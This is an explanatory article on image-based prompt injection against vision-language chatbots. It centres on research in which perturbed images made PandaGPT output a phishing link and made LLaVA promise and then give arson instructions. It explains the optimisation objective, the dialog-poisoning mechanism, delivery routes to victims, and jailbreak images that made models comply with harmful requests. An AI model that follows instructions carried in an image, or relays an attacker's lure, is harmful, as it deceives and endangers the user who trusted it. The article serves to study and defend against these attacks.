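# Phishing messages and arson instructions delivered to chatbot users through images

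## How an image can carry instructions to a chatbot

Image-based prompt injection is an attack on chatbots that run on vision-language models, which are language models that take both images and text as input. An attacker alters a picture so that when a victim uploads it and asks an ordinary question about it, the chatbot gives the reply the attacker wants. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues at Cornell Tech altered one image so that a chatbot gave its user a phishing message (a message meant to lure the reader into a fraud) and another so that a chatbot told its user how to burn down a house. In both cases the user had only asked for a description of the picture.

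### From pixels to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. It uses the whole sequence of vectors to compute which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

To make such a model handle pictures, developers put two more parts in front of it. An image encoder, itself a neural network, turns the picture into vectors. A projector then converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for its own tokens. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the typical arrangement: the image vectors and the text vectors form one joined sequence, and the language model generates its answer from that sequence, token by token. Bagdasaryan and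 colleagues put the design in one line:

$$\theta(x^T, x^I) = \theta_{dec}\big(\theta_{emb}(x^T) \,\|\, \phi_{enc}(x^I)\big)$$

Here $x^T$ is the user's text and $x^I$ is the image. The function $\theta_{emb}$ looks up the text vectors, and $\phi_{enc}$ is the image encoder. The double bar means "placed end to end", and $\theta_{dec}$ is the part of the language model that produces the answer. The formula leaves out the projector and the exact position of the image within the text.

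According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid and produces a vector for each of the 4,096 squares. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring squares reduces the number to 256, and these go into the prompt. An image therefore takes up as much of the prompt as 256 tokens of text, which is a fairly long paragraph. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, the image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

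Most current large vision-language models combine an encoder, a projector and a language model in this way, according to *LRCP* (2026). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) contrasts this design with cross-attention, in which layers inside the language model draw on the image vectors directly. Qwen3-VL keeps the three parts but also feeds features from several encoder layers into matching layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In all these designs, numbers computed from the picture enter the same calculation as numbers computed from the user's words.

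### No line between data and instructions

Someone who asks a chatbot to describe a photograph intends the question as an instruction and the photograph as material to work on, but the formula has no term for that difference.

The format of a chatbot's training data does not necessarily separate the user's instructions from the contents of an image. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, one of the two chatbots that the Cornell Tech group later attacked. LLaVA was trained on conversations that alternate between a human and an assistant. The human's first turn contained the picture and the question, in random order, and the pair was treated as the instruction. The training therefore taught the model to follow the contents of a field that included the picture. Some other models surround the image with special markers, but as *Are aligned neural networks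 adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes them, these markers only separate one kind of input from another, so they don't indicate whose instructions the model should follow.

Plain text has the same problem. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional language model assigns a token the same vector whether it belongs to a command or to a document the model should summarise, so the model has to work out the token's role from context. They rotate the vectors of all data tokens by a fixed amount, which makes the role readable from the first layer onward. This reduced the average success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard test, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one. The experiments covered only text, and the method needs an application that can label its inputs in advance. Labelling every uploaded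 photograph as data could cause problems, because people also photograph exam questions and forms and expect the chatbot to act on the words in them.

Commercial systems mark roles with tags that separate the developer's text, the user's text and material fetched by tools. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the role a model assigns to a passage. They estimated that role with probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. In a case study on the open model gpt-oss-20b, they used text in the style of the model's own private reasoning. The probes gave this text an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tag, 83% with no tag and 85% with the tag for user messages. The estimates depended almost entirely on style rather than on the tag. This finding is also about text,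 but it makes it doubtful that a tag around a picture would determine the role the model assigns to its contents.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers can prevent this permanently because database engines treat commands and data differently and can be told which is which. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such built-in distinction. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but David C doubts that such measures will ever stop the attacks entirely. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to the telephone network, which used to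 carry voices and control signals on the same line, so that people could operate the switch by whistling into the receiver. A separate channel for the control signals fixed this in the 1980s. Zverev and colleagues are in effect trying to build such a channel for language models, but so far theirs does not fully separate instructions from data.

### Injection and jailbreak

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which instructions reach a model through third-party content. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. Greshake and colleagues worked mainly with web pages and emails, and attacked Bing Chat as well as test applications of their own. They also expected attackers to hide prompts in images, and constructed an example.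 In another attack they listed, a web page adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes it all into ChatGPT. Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied this idea to images. A chatbot with no connection to the outside world is still exposed, because its user will bring in an image from an email or a website and ask about it.

A jailbreak, unlike an indirect injection, is an attempt by the user to make a model break its own safety rules. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep using one term when they mean the other. The confusion matters because the two attacks have different victims. A jailbreaker reads the model's answer and can rephrase the request if the model refuses. Any harm falls on other people, or on the developer whose rules have failed. In an indirect injection, the attacker is absent, and an honest user asks the question, reads the output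 and is harmed by it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who neither sees nor controls the conversation before or after the user asks about the picture.

The attacker's absence makes the attack harder in some ways. The picture has to work on the first try, with a question whose wording the attacker can only guess, and it has to look ordinary enough that someone will upload it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a "malicious user" from a "malicious third-party" and note that the malicious user doesn't need stealth. But content that arrives indirectly may escape checks on what users type. Greshake and colleagues found in 2023 that Bing Chat ended the session when a user entered a jailbreak prompt, but the jailbreak worked when the prompt came in through a web page.

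The Cornell Tech image was an injection rather than a jailbreak because it delivered arson instructions to a user who had not asked for them. A jailbreaker might also want such instructions, so the content of the answer does not determine which attack took place.

### Printed words and computed pixels

An image can carry an attacker's instructions in two ways. In a printed-text injection, the instructions appear in the image as words, which a person may or may not notice. In a perturbation-based injection, the attacker computes changes to the pixel values that steer the model's output without adding any readable text.

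Instructions printed in an image work only if the model can read them. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues simply added text to their pictures, the method failed on both chatbots in their study, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Commercial systems of the same year were better at reading text and more vulnerable to this method. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) reports that Google Bard and Microsoft Bing read the words inside images and treated them as instructions. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) blended text into photographs so that people would be unlikely to spot it, and got the output they wanted from GPT-4-turbo in up to 64% of attempts. However, they sent each photograph without a user's question that might conflict with the hidden instructions, so the rate in a normal conversation could well be lower. GPT-4-turbo was also an old model by then.

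The method of computing pixel changes comes from older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a neural network produces the wrong output. In the classic case, the network $f$ sorts images into categories and gives an image $x$ the right label, $f(x) = y$. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $f(x + \delta) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a label the attacker has chosen. Trial and error would be too slow, but a network is a long chain of smooth arithmetic, so anyone who has a copy can calculate, for every pixel at once, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would bring the output closer to the target. These directions make up the gradient. The attacker shifts the pixels a little in those directions, recalculates, and repeats until the output changes. With a vision-language model, the target is a piece of text instead of a label, and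 the attacker looks for pixels that make that text the most probable reply.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

The same search works badly on words. A pixel's brightness can change from 120 to 121, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from "house" to "horse", so methods for text have to swap whole tokens and test the result. An image also allows far more variations than text of the same token length. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated that an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which fills 32 token positions in the open model MiniGPT-4, can take about $10^{362507}$ different values. Thirty-two words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow $10^{128}$ combinations.

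Qi and colleagues also compared the two searches on the same goal. The text search did worse, despite using roughly 12 times as much computation. Carlini and colleagues tested two text-search methods on puzzles for the small language model GPT-2 that they knew had solutions. The better method solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. Their image attacks, meant to make three open vision-language models produce short toxic phrases, succeeded every time.

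These results apply to the search methods of 2023, and Qi and colleagues say that no theorem guarantees the gap and that better text methods could narrow it. It had not closed by July 2026, when *GhostPrompt* (2026) still called optimisation over discrete text inherently difficult. An exception on the image side is models that convert pictures into discrete tokens, as if from a visual vocabulary, so that a slight change to a pixel usually alters nothing. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) describes a smooth substitute for the conversion step that yielded working jailbreak images for more than 70% of the prompts tried, so discrete image tokens seem to make attacks harder without reliably preventing them.

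### Access, transfer and success rates

Calculating a gradient requires white-box access, which means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most commercial chatbots allow only black-box access, which means that users can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the weights. Black-box access is enough for an attack that uses words printed in the image. An attacker who wants to use computed pixels against a black-box model can build the image on another model and hope that it also works on the target, an effect researchers call transfer.

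An attack image computed on one model often works only partially on others. Qi and colleagues measured how often models continued provocative prompts with toxic text. Their version of LLaVA did so 9.2% of the time without an attack, 52.3% with an image computed on LLaVA itself, and only 17.9% with an image computed on MiniGPT-4. Using MiniGPT-4 as the source had a larger effect on InstructBLIP, which shares its underlying language model, and raised the rate from 34.2% to 57.5%. Images computed on models with discrete visual tokens did not transfer to other models at all. Yang and colleagues report 66.36% success in a black-box setting with images built on public models, but their attacker knew the user's question beforehand.

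Percentages like this last one are attack success rates, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. In one configuration, Nagaraja and colleagues succeeded in 214 of 800 attempts, a rate of 26.75%. Such a rate means little unless we know how the model behaves without an attack. When Qi and colleagues showed MiniGPT-4 an ordinary picture, it gave harmful answers to 50.1% of their requests about violence and crime. Their most effective image raised that to 87.3%, so the attack accounts for about 37 percentage points. When the attacker wants the model to produce one particular message, the rate without an attack is practically zero, so the attack accounts for the whole rate.

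A modest success rate also has different consequences in the two kinds of attack. At 26.75%, a jailbreaker needs about four tries to get one answer. In an indirect injection, each attempt involves a different person, so if 800 people asked about such a picture and the rate held, 214 would get the attacker's reply.

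## The image that made a chatbot output a phishing message

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the simpler of their two attacks a targeted-output attack. The chatbot answers the user's first question with a text that the attacker wrote beforehand. They tried it on PandaGPT, an open research chatbot that accepts sounds as well as images. Besides the phishing image, they made a sound clip that had the same effect. (In their other attack, dialog poisoning, the first reply contains an instruction that the later replies follow.)

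Dark Reading's *LLMs Open to Manipulation Using Doctored Images, Audio* (2023) describes the sound clip in more detail. The user asks PandaGPT to describe the sound, and the reply directs them to a malicious web address, supposedly to learn more about the "very rare bird" that made it. The pretext is sensible because the attacker chooses the recording and can guess what people will ask about it. The lure can therefore read like an answer to the question, whereas a warning about a frozen bank account would look out of place.

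Ben Nassi, one of the four researchers, presented the work at the security conference Black Hat Europe in December 2023. A phishing example in his slides, Nassi (2023), *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds*, is labeled LLaVA, but the paper names PandaGPT as the target of its phishing image. The slides may show a second example, or the difference may be a mistake.

### The objective

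To calculate pixel changes, an attacker needs a number that measures how far the model is from giving the wanted reply. In the notation used earlier for a vision-language model, Bagdasaryan and colleagues look for

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\Big(\theta_{dec}\big(\theta_{emb}(x^T)\,\|\,\phi_{enc}(x^I+\delta)\big),\; y^*\Big)$$

As before, $x^T$ is the user's question, $x^I$ is the original picture and $\delta$ is the change to its pixels. The target $y^*$ is now the attacker's text. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the attacker's text a low probability and close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce it. The symbol $\min_\delta$ means that the attacker searches for the pixel change with the smallest loss. The search changes only $\delta$, not the model's weights, the question or the attacker's text.

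The loss they use is cross-entropy, a standard measure that adds up the model's "surprise" at each token of the target:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y^*_i \,\big|\, x^T,\; x^I+\delta,\; y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{i-1}\big)$$

The text has $n$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to token number $i$. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the loss, and one with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1. At each step, the model receives the attacker's earlier tokens as if it had already produced them, which is called teacher forcing. Without it, one wrong token near the beginning would make the scores for the rest of the message meaningless.

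The same picture can work on one occasion and fail on the next because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, according to its probability. If the message has 20 tokens and the altered picture gives each of them a probability of 90%, the exact message appears only about 12% of the time. At 99% per token, it appears about 82% of the time. A message with one wrong word may work just as well for phishing, unless the mistake is in the web address.

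The attacker can't know the user's question, $x^T$, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest using known questions from a plausible set in its place. People tend to ask a few predictable things about a picture they upload, so not knowing the exact question is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

They had also tried a more direct method, which failed. They altered the picture to try to make the image encoder give it the same vectors as a written prompt, so that the language model would process the picture as that prompt. But the encoder and the text vectors were trained separately, and image and text vectors occupy different regions of the vector space, so no picture comes close to a given sentence. PandaGPT's encoder, ImageBind, also condenses an entire picture into one vector, the same length as the vector for a single text token, and a sentence needs many. A picture that did match would also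 have lost its own content, so the chatbot could no longer have discussed it.

The successful attack avoids all this because the picture only has to make the first word of the message the model's most likely next word, then the second, and so on. The picture doesn't have to contain the message in any text-like form. In PandaGPT, a single vector was enough to do this.

### Who knows what

Besides an honest user and an absent attacker, the threat model (the assumptions about who can do what) specifies that nobody has tampered with the chatbot and that the attacker has its weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues defend the assumption about weights on the grounds that developers had openly released even very capable models such as LLaMA, and that the code of closed models might leak through a security breach.

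This lets the attacker refine the image extensively before the attack, but not adjust it once the attack begins. The search runs entirely on the attacker's own copy of the model, where failed attempts have few consequences and nobody can observe them. The attacker then sends out the finished file and won't learn whether it worked.

The attacker also has to know which model the victim uses because, according to Nassi, each model requires its own perturbation. This makes the attack nearly useless in practice against a research system like PandaGPT, since hardly anyone who receives the picture will ask PandaGPT about it. The attack is more worrying when a product with many users runs on a model whose weights are public.

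### The user as carrier

Cutting the chatbot off from the internet doesn't stop the attack, because the user uploads the attacker's image. If the chatbot then outputs a malicious link, the user can open it in a browser.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues list several ways to get a picture or recording to the user. An attacker could embed the picture in an email that looks like marketing, use it as the candidate's photograph in a CV, or send the recording as a WhatsApp voice message. The attacker could also put either one on a web page and bring people there with advertising banners or clickjacking, which tricks people into clicking on something other than what they think they are clicking on. None of these routes requires a break-in, and most are ordinary advertising channels.

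Once the picture is on someone's screen, that person must still decide to ask a chatbot about it. Few recruiters would ask for a description of a candidate's face, although many might upload a whole CV. The people most likely to ask are those who can't see the picture well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention descriptions for visually impaired users as one use of such models, but don't connect this with their attack. These users would routinely ask the question the attacker expects, and a visible disturbance in the image wouldn't warn them.

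Nassi adds routes in which the user doesn't need to upload anything. A chatbot built into a browser might interpret a picture on the page the user is reading. An email program with a built-in language model might describe the images in incoming messages, and in Nassi's example the description turns into an offer of cheap tickets with a malicious link. The slides also include Wikipedia, where one compromised file could reach many systems. These routes remove the user's decision to ask, which was the weakest step in the original scenario, but they no longer involve an isolated chatbot.

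### Limits of the demonstration

A single example is enough to show that the attack is possible, since PandaGPT wouldn't have produced that message by chance. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues published no success rate, and their examples don't show how often such a picture works or how many an attacker would have to try. They called the examples initial proofs of concept and warned that other people might not get exactly the same dialogues, because the models' replies vary. They also argued that an attack that sometimes fails can still be a meaningful risk.

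Their broadest claim is that the method can put any prompt into any image or recording. The formula doesn't restrict the picture or the text, but they didn't test the claim on a range of pictures and messages. Longer messages ought to be harder to produce, since each additional token is another chance for the reply to go wrong.

Both chatbots were small, with 7 billion parameters, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues called them relatively simple. Every conversation about an image began with the same request to describe it. The formula allows for a set of questions, but the experiments don't show how PandaGPT would have replied to someone who asked where the photograph came from or whether it was genuine.

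They also set no limit on how much the pixels could change, whereas research on adversarial examples often caps the change to each pixel so that people won't notice it. The phishing image could change everywhere, but in some of their other examples the changes affected only part of the picture and looked like a processing fault. In a comment under Schneier on Security's *Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan agreed with a reader that the altered images and recordings were of lower quality, and expected further tuning to improve them. Nassi also lists visibility as a limitation and adds that compression may break the attack, which matters for delivery because messaging services and websites often compress the files people send.

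Visible damage to an image may protect users less than one would hope, because people see blurry and badly compressed pictures every day. A picture's strange look might even prompt someone to ask a chatbot what it shows.

### From the message to the harm

A phishing message causes harm only if the user believes it, opens the link, and then types in a password or installs something. The 2023 experiments stopped at the chatbot's reply and involved no users. According to the abstract in Thinkst's catalogue entry for the Black Hat talk, *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds* (2023), the images and recordings caused the two models to "manipulate the user to visit a compromised website". This describes the text the models produced, and nobody measured whether it would have persuaded anyone.

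Ordinary phishing gives some idea of how often people click. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 participants in four groups for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. In the control group, 12% clicked. Emails that AI wrote and personalised without human help had a 54% click rate, the same as emails by human experts. An injected message is probably closer to the control emails in one respect, because the attacker writes it in advance and can't tailor it to whoever uploads the picture.

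The injected message has an advantage over email because it appears to come from an assistant the user chose to consult. Interfaces can strengthen that impression. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported a demonstration by Permiso Security in which ChatGPT summarised a web page and displayed the attacker's links as clickable parts of its own reply. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that people ask "Is this safe?" of an unexpected email but "Is this done?" of an assistant's work.

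The argument is plausible but lacks direct evidence. The closest controlled experiments tested whether people notice manipulation, follow a chatbot's advice or tell it personal facts. None counted clicks on a phishing link in a chatbot's reply.

### Whether people notice

Li and colleagues had 303 people work with AI agents that the researchers had secretly hijacked. These agents were language models that could use tools such as email or a code repository. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, answering emails or planning a trip. Five of the nine attacks were indirect prompt injections, including a hidden note in a CV that changed the ranking of candidates. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" answers along with "yes".

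Only 8.6% of users sensed a problem when shown a one-time disclaimer at the start, similar to what most chatbots show. A reminder next to every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25%. Just 2.7% correctly described the attack. Technical expertise didn't help. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the IT professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the other users.

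These rates probably overstate how easily a phishing image would go unnoticed. A manipulated ranking looks like any other ranking, and the participants had no special reason to check it, whereas a link the user didn't ask for is plainly visible. But the most effective alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious. Such an alert requires a way to recognise suspicious output, and PandaGPT had none.

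Experiments on chatbot advertising are relevant because advertisements, like injected phishing messages, serve somebody other than the user. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot whose replies contained no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a disclosure. About 49% of those shown the disclosure still noticed no advertising. Participants found the replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than the replies without advertisements. A product recommendation in a useful answer is much less suspicious than a reply containing only a phishing message, so the result applies best to injected messages that also answer the user's question.

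### Whether people follow the advice

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

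Among people who used the search page, which moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The figure was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that merely listed those books first. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. Adding a clear "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered it only to 55.5%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A chatbot told to hide its intentions persuaded fewer people, 40.7%, but only 14.6% of its users reported any bias.

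So what the chatbot wrote had a large effect, and position on the screen had little. This suggests that users may not ignore a lure in a chatbot's reply. But these participants had asked for recommendations, and the chatbot could adapt its arguments to each of them over several turns. An injected message is the same for everyone and has only one chance to persuade each user. The stakes were also very low, since most participants in every group took a dollar when the researchers offered it in place of the book. People may be more careful with a link that requires their password.

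Security advice is closer to the dangerous case. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most sceptical of advice on encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with what they already believed. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the false explanation fitted their existing ideas.

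Fifteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, and the set-up encouraged compliance because participants used a virtual machine in a laboratory, had no internet connection to check anything, and were told to ask the chatbot. The results are still useful because they show that people resisted advice that contradicted something they knew. A link to further information about a bird would not do that, so it may meet less resistance.

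*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, without knowing that one was a language model instructed to pass as human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) installed the app the model recommended, and about four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. The apps were different, which might explain part of the gap. The volunteers were also doing a favour for someone they believed to be a person, after a week of friendly conversation. A single reply about a photograph can't build that kind of trust, although a user may already trust the chatbot after months of use.

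### Requests for personal data

The Black Hat abstract also lists information gathering, in which images or recordings made the models output requests for the user's personally identifiable information. The 2023 paper contains no example of this. It is also difficult under the threat model because the attacker never sees the conversation. A user who types a phone number into the chat gives it to the chatbot's operator, and the attacker gains nothing unless the information leaves the chat, for instance through a form on a linked page. In that case, the request is another phishing message and depends on the user clicking the link.

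People readily answer such requests. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open models with one of four sets of hidden instructions. One set was harmless. The other three told the chatbot to ask for personal facts outright, after answering the user's question, or while offering sympathy and short stories about other people. For comparison, the researchers offered a voluntary form that promised a more personal conversation in return for the same kind of information.

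Over 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% on the form. The two blunter chatbots collected the most information, but they also made people suspicious. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, 33 of whom had talked to one of the blunter chatbots. The sympathetic chatbot collected less than those two but still far more than the harmless one, and users trusted them equally.

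People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, which are of limited use to a thief. They shared information about health or income less often. The sympathetic approach also needs several turns, so it would suit dialog poisoning better than a targeted-output attack, which controls only one reply.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in "vishing", or phishing by telephone. An AI voice system called 240 participants who were playing employees of an invented company with invented secrets. It got sensitive information from 52% of them. The figure was 77% among those who had received no warning and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. Real employees might be more guarded, since the participants had nothing to lose by giving away a fictional secret. But the caller was a stranger on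 the telephone, the sort of contact people have learned to distrust, and a third of the most strongly warned group still complied. Someone who asks a chatbot about a picture has usually had no warning that the picture could affect the answer.

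## The image that made a chatbot explain how to burn down a house

The Cornell Tech group's second kind of attack, dialog poisoning, affects the rest of a conversation as well as the first reply. In the most alarming example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues took a picture of a crying boy and blended in an instruction to tell the user how to burn down the house. They then asked the chatbot LLaVA to describe the picture. They published this conversation next to one about the unaltered picture for comparison.

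The phishing image had to make the model produce the attacker's entire message, but the image of the crying boy only had to make LLaVA produce a short instruction, and LLaVA supplied the rest.

### The legend of the Crying Boy

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the picture notorious and "cursed". It is one of the cheap prints of tearful children that sold in huge numbers in British department stores in the 1960s and 1970s. Many were by the Italian painter Bruno Amadio, who signed them "G. Bragolin". In *Tears for Fears*, the folklorist David Clarke (2026) traces the curse to a report in a Sheffield newspaper on 2 September 1985. A chip-pan fire had badly damaged a family's house in the mining village of Swallownest, but a Crying Boy print in the lounge had survived. The father's brother, a firefighter, had warned the family that he kept finding the same print at house fires. John Murphy, who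 wrote the report, later told Clarke he thought he had created the idea of a curse.

Two days later the story reached The Sun, which then sold about 4.1 million copies a day. Frightened readers sent the paper some 2,500 prints, and its staff burned them on a bonfire in time for Halloween. The South Yorkshire fire service explained that the fires had ordinary causes, and that the prints often survived because they were printed on dense hardboard, which is very difficult to ignite. The Sun ignored this. In 2000 a writer added a story about an orphan who had posed for the painter and brought fire wherever he settled, but Clarke found no factual basis for it.

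The legend makes the picture a good lure. Someone who finds it online might well ask a chatbot what it is, and a reply about a burning house would seem less out of place than it would for a holiday photograph. The "very rare bird" in the phishing sound clip worked in a similar way. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues don't explain their choice, which may have been a joke. A user who knew the legend might also take the chatbot's reply as a joke.

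### How the instruction stays in the conversation

A language model doesn't remember earlier replies by itself. To keep a conversation going, the chatbot's software gives the model the whole exchange again each time, with the user's newest message at the end. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write this as

$$y_n = \theta(h \,\|\, x_n), \qquad h = x_1 \,\|\, y_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, x_{n-1} \,\|\, y_{n-1}$$

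The user's messages are $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the chatbot's replies are $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and $h$ is the conversation history. The chatbot's input includes this history, which contains its own earlier replies, so anyone who controls one reply controls some of the input for every later reply.

The attack begins with the same search as for the phishing image, except that the target text is now an instruction, $w$. The user uploads the finished picture, $x^{I^*}$, and asks for a description. The model's first reply contains $w$, and the software adds that reply to the history. When the user sends a second message, the model computes

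$$y_2 = \theta\big(x_1^T \,\|\, x^{I^*} \,\|\, w \,\|\, x_2^T\big)$$

The superscript $T$ marks the user's text. The attacker's instruction is now in the middle of the conversation as ordinary words, and the model follows it in the second reply. The instruction is still there for the third and fourth messages. By then the history also contains replies that follow it, which may make the model more likely to keep following it, because language models tend to continue patterns.

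The first reply has to present the instruction $w$ as something to obey. An attacker can make the model output the marker that opens a user's turn, followed by the instruction, so that the user appears to have typed it. But a chatbot's software may filter that marker out of replies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead made the model write that it would follow the instruction, as though unprompted.

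This arrangement works even though the attacker can't know what the user will ask after the first question. The pixels only need to make the model produce one sentence, which the model then applies to the rest of the conversation. But the attacker no longer chooses the exact words of the later replies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the attack's limits to how well the model follows instructions and keeps track of a conversation, rather than to the injection method. They expected more complex models to follow more sophisticated instructions.

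The other instructions were harmless. Images made LLaVA talk like a pirate or Harry Potter and mention the word "cow", and a sound recording made PandaGPT mention Italy. In the cow example, LLaVA still discussed the picture while working in the word. An ordinary adversarial example might have stopped LLaVA from recognising a crying child, which a user would soon notice. Dialog poisoning leaves the chatbot useful enough for the conversation to continue.

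### What the user sees

The instruction enters the conversation history through a reply that the user can read. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that this makes the attack "not stealthy". They suggest that paraphrasing the instruction could disguise it, if the model can still follow the paraphrase, but they didn't test this.

How much the visibility matters depends on the instruction. Few people would overlook a chatbot announcing that it was going to explain how to burn down the house. Anyone alarmed can end the attack by closing the chat, because a new conversation starts with an empty history (unless the product carries information over from old chats). But an instruction to recommend a certain brand might pass for a clumsy sentence at the end of a long description. The experiment in which most people failed to notice that researchers had hijacked their AI agents suggests that users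 don't read such output very critically, although those agents didn't announce what they were going to do.

The chatbot's first reply contains the attacker's instruction but not the dangerous details, so a user who stops there never receives them. Almost any second message, even "What do you mean?", will prompt the model to give them, because the instruction is now in the conversation history.

Noticing that something is wrong also helps less here than with phishing, where a wary user can avoid clicking the link. Reading dangerous or upsetting text can itself cause some of the harm, even if a child finds the reply strange.

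### The jailbreak images of 2023

Two other groups published attacks with computed images in the same summer, but in theirs the user wants the harmful text. Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, and altered an image until a model became likely to produce them. They then gave the model this image along with requests it would normally tend to refuse. To their surprise, it also complied with requests that had nothing to do with the 66 sentences, including one for instructions on how to commit a murder. They saw the effect in all three open models they attacked.

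Their explanation draws on prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. This can work about as well as retraining the model. By this account, the image had in effect adapted the model to the task of behaving badly, and the model generalised from a few examples.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues wanted to show that safety training which holds up in normal use can fail against an adversary. They put less emphasis than Qi and colleagues on finding a single image that would work for many requests.

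In these jailbreaks, the user makes the harmful request and the image stops the model from refusing. The picture of the crying boy supplies the request itself, but nothing in the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues is designed to stop a refusal, so the attack depended on LLaVA answering requests about arson. It may have done so readily in 2023, since MiniGPT-4, which uses a language model from the same family as their version of LLaVA, often gave harmful answers even with an ordinary picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues don't report how LLaVA would have answered a user who asked about arson directly, so the example doesn't show that the picture stopped it from refusing.

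A stricter model might output the instruction in its first reply and then refuse to act on it. But a refusal fits badly after a promise to comply, so a model that predicts likely text could be more inclined to follow the instruction. An attacker might also try to use one image both to weaken the model's refusals and to insert the instruction, which neither Qi and colleagues nor Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried.

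### Who would be harmed

A would-be arsonist gains almost nothing from such a picture. Computing it requires the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can ask the model directly. Other people can download an open-weight model and ask that. Setting fire to a house also doesn't take much specialist knowledge, so the information would have little value even if it were hard to get from a chatbot.

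The arson example may show only that an attacker can control the chatbot's answers. The pirate and cow examples show the same mechanism, and an arson example draws more attention to a paper. It's also hard to see what most attackers would gain. A successful phishing message can earn money, whereas a stranger who unexpectedly receives arson instructions will almost certainly not burn anything down. For a fire to result, someone would have to upload the picture, carry on after a bizarre first reply, get usable instructions from the model and then act on them. Nobody has measured how often people would act on such instructions, but it must be very rare. Arson instructions are also easier for a filter on the chatbot's answers to catch than a link that looks like any other link.

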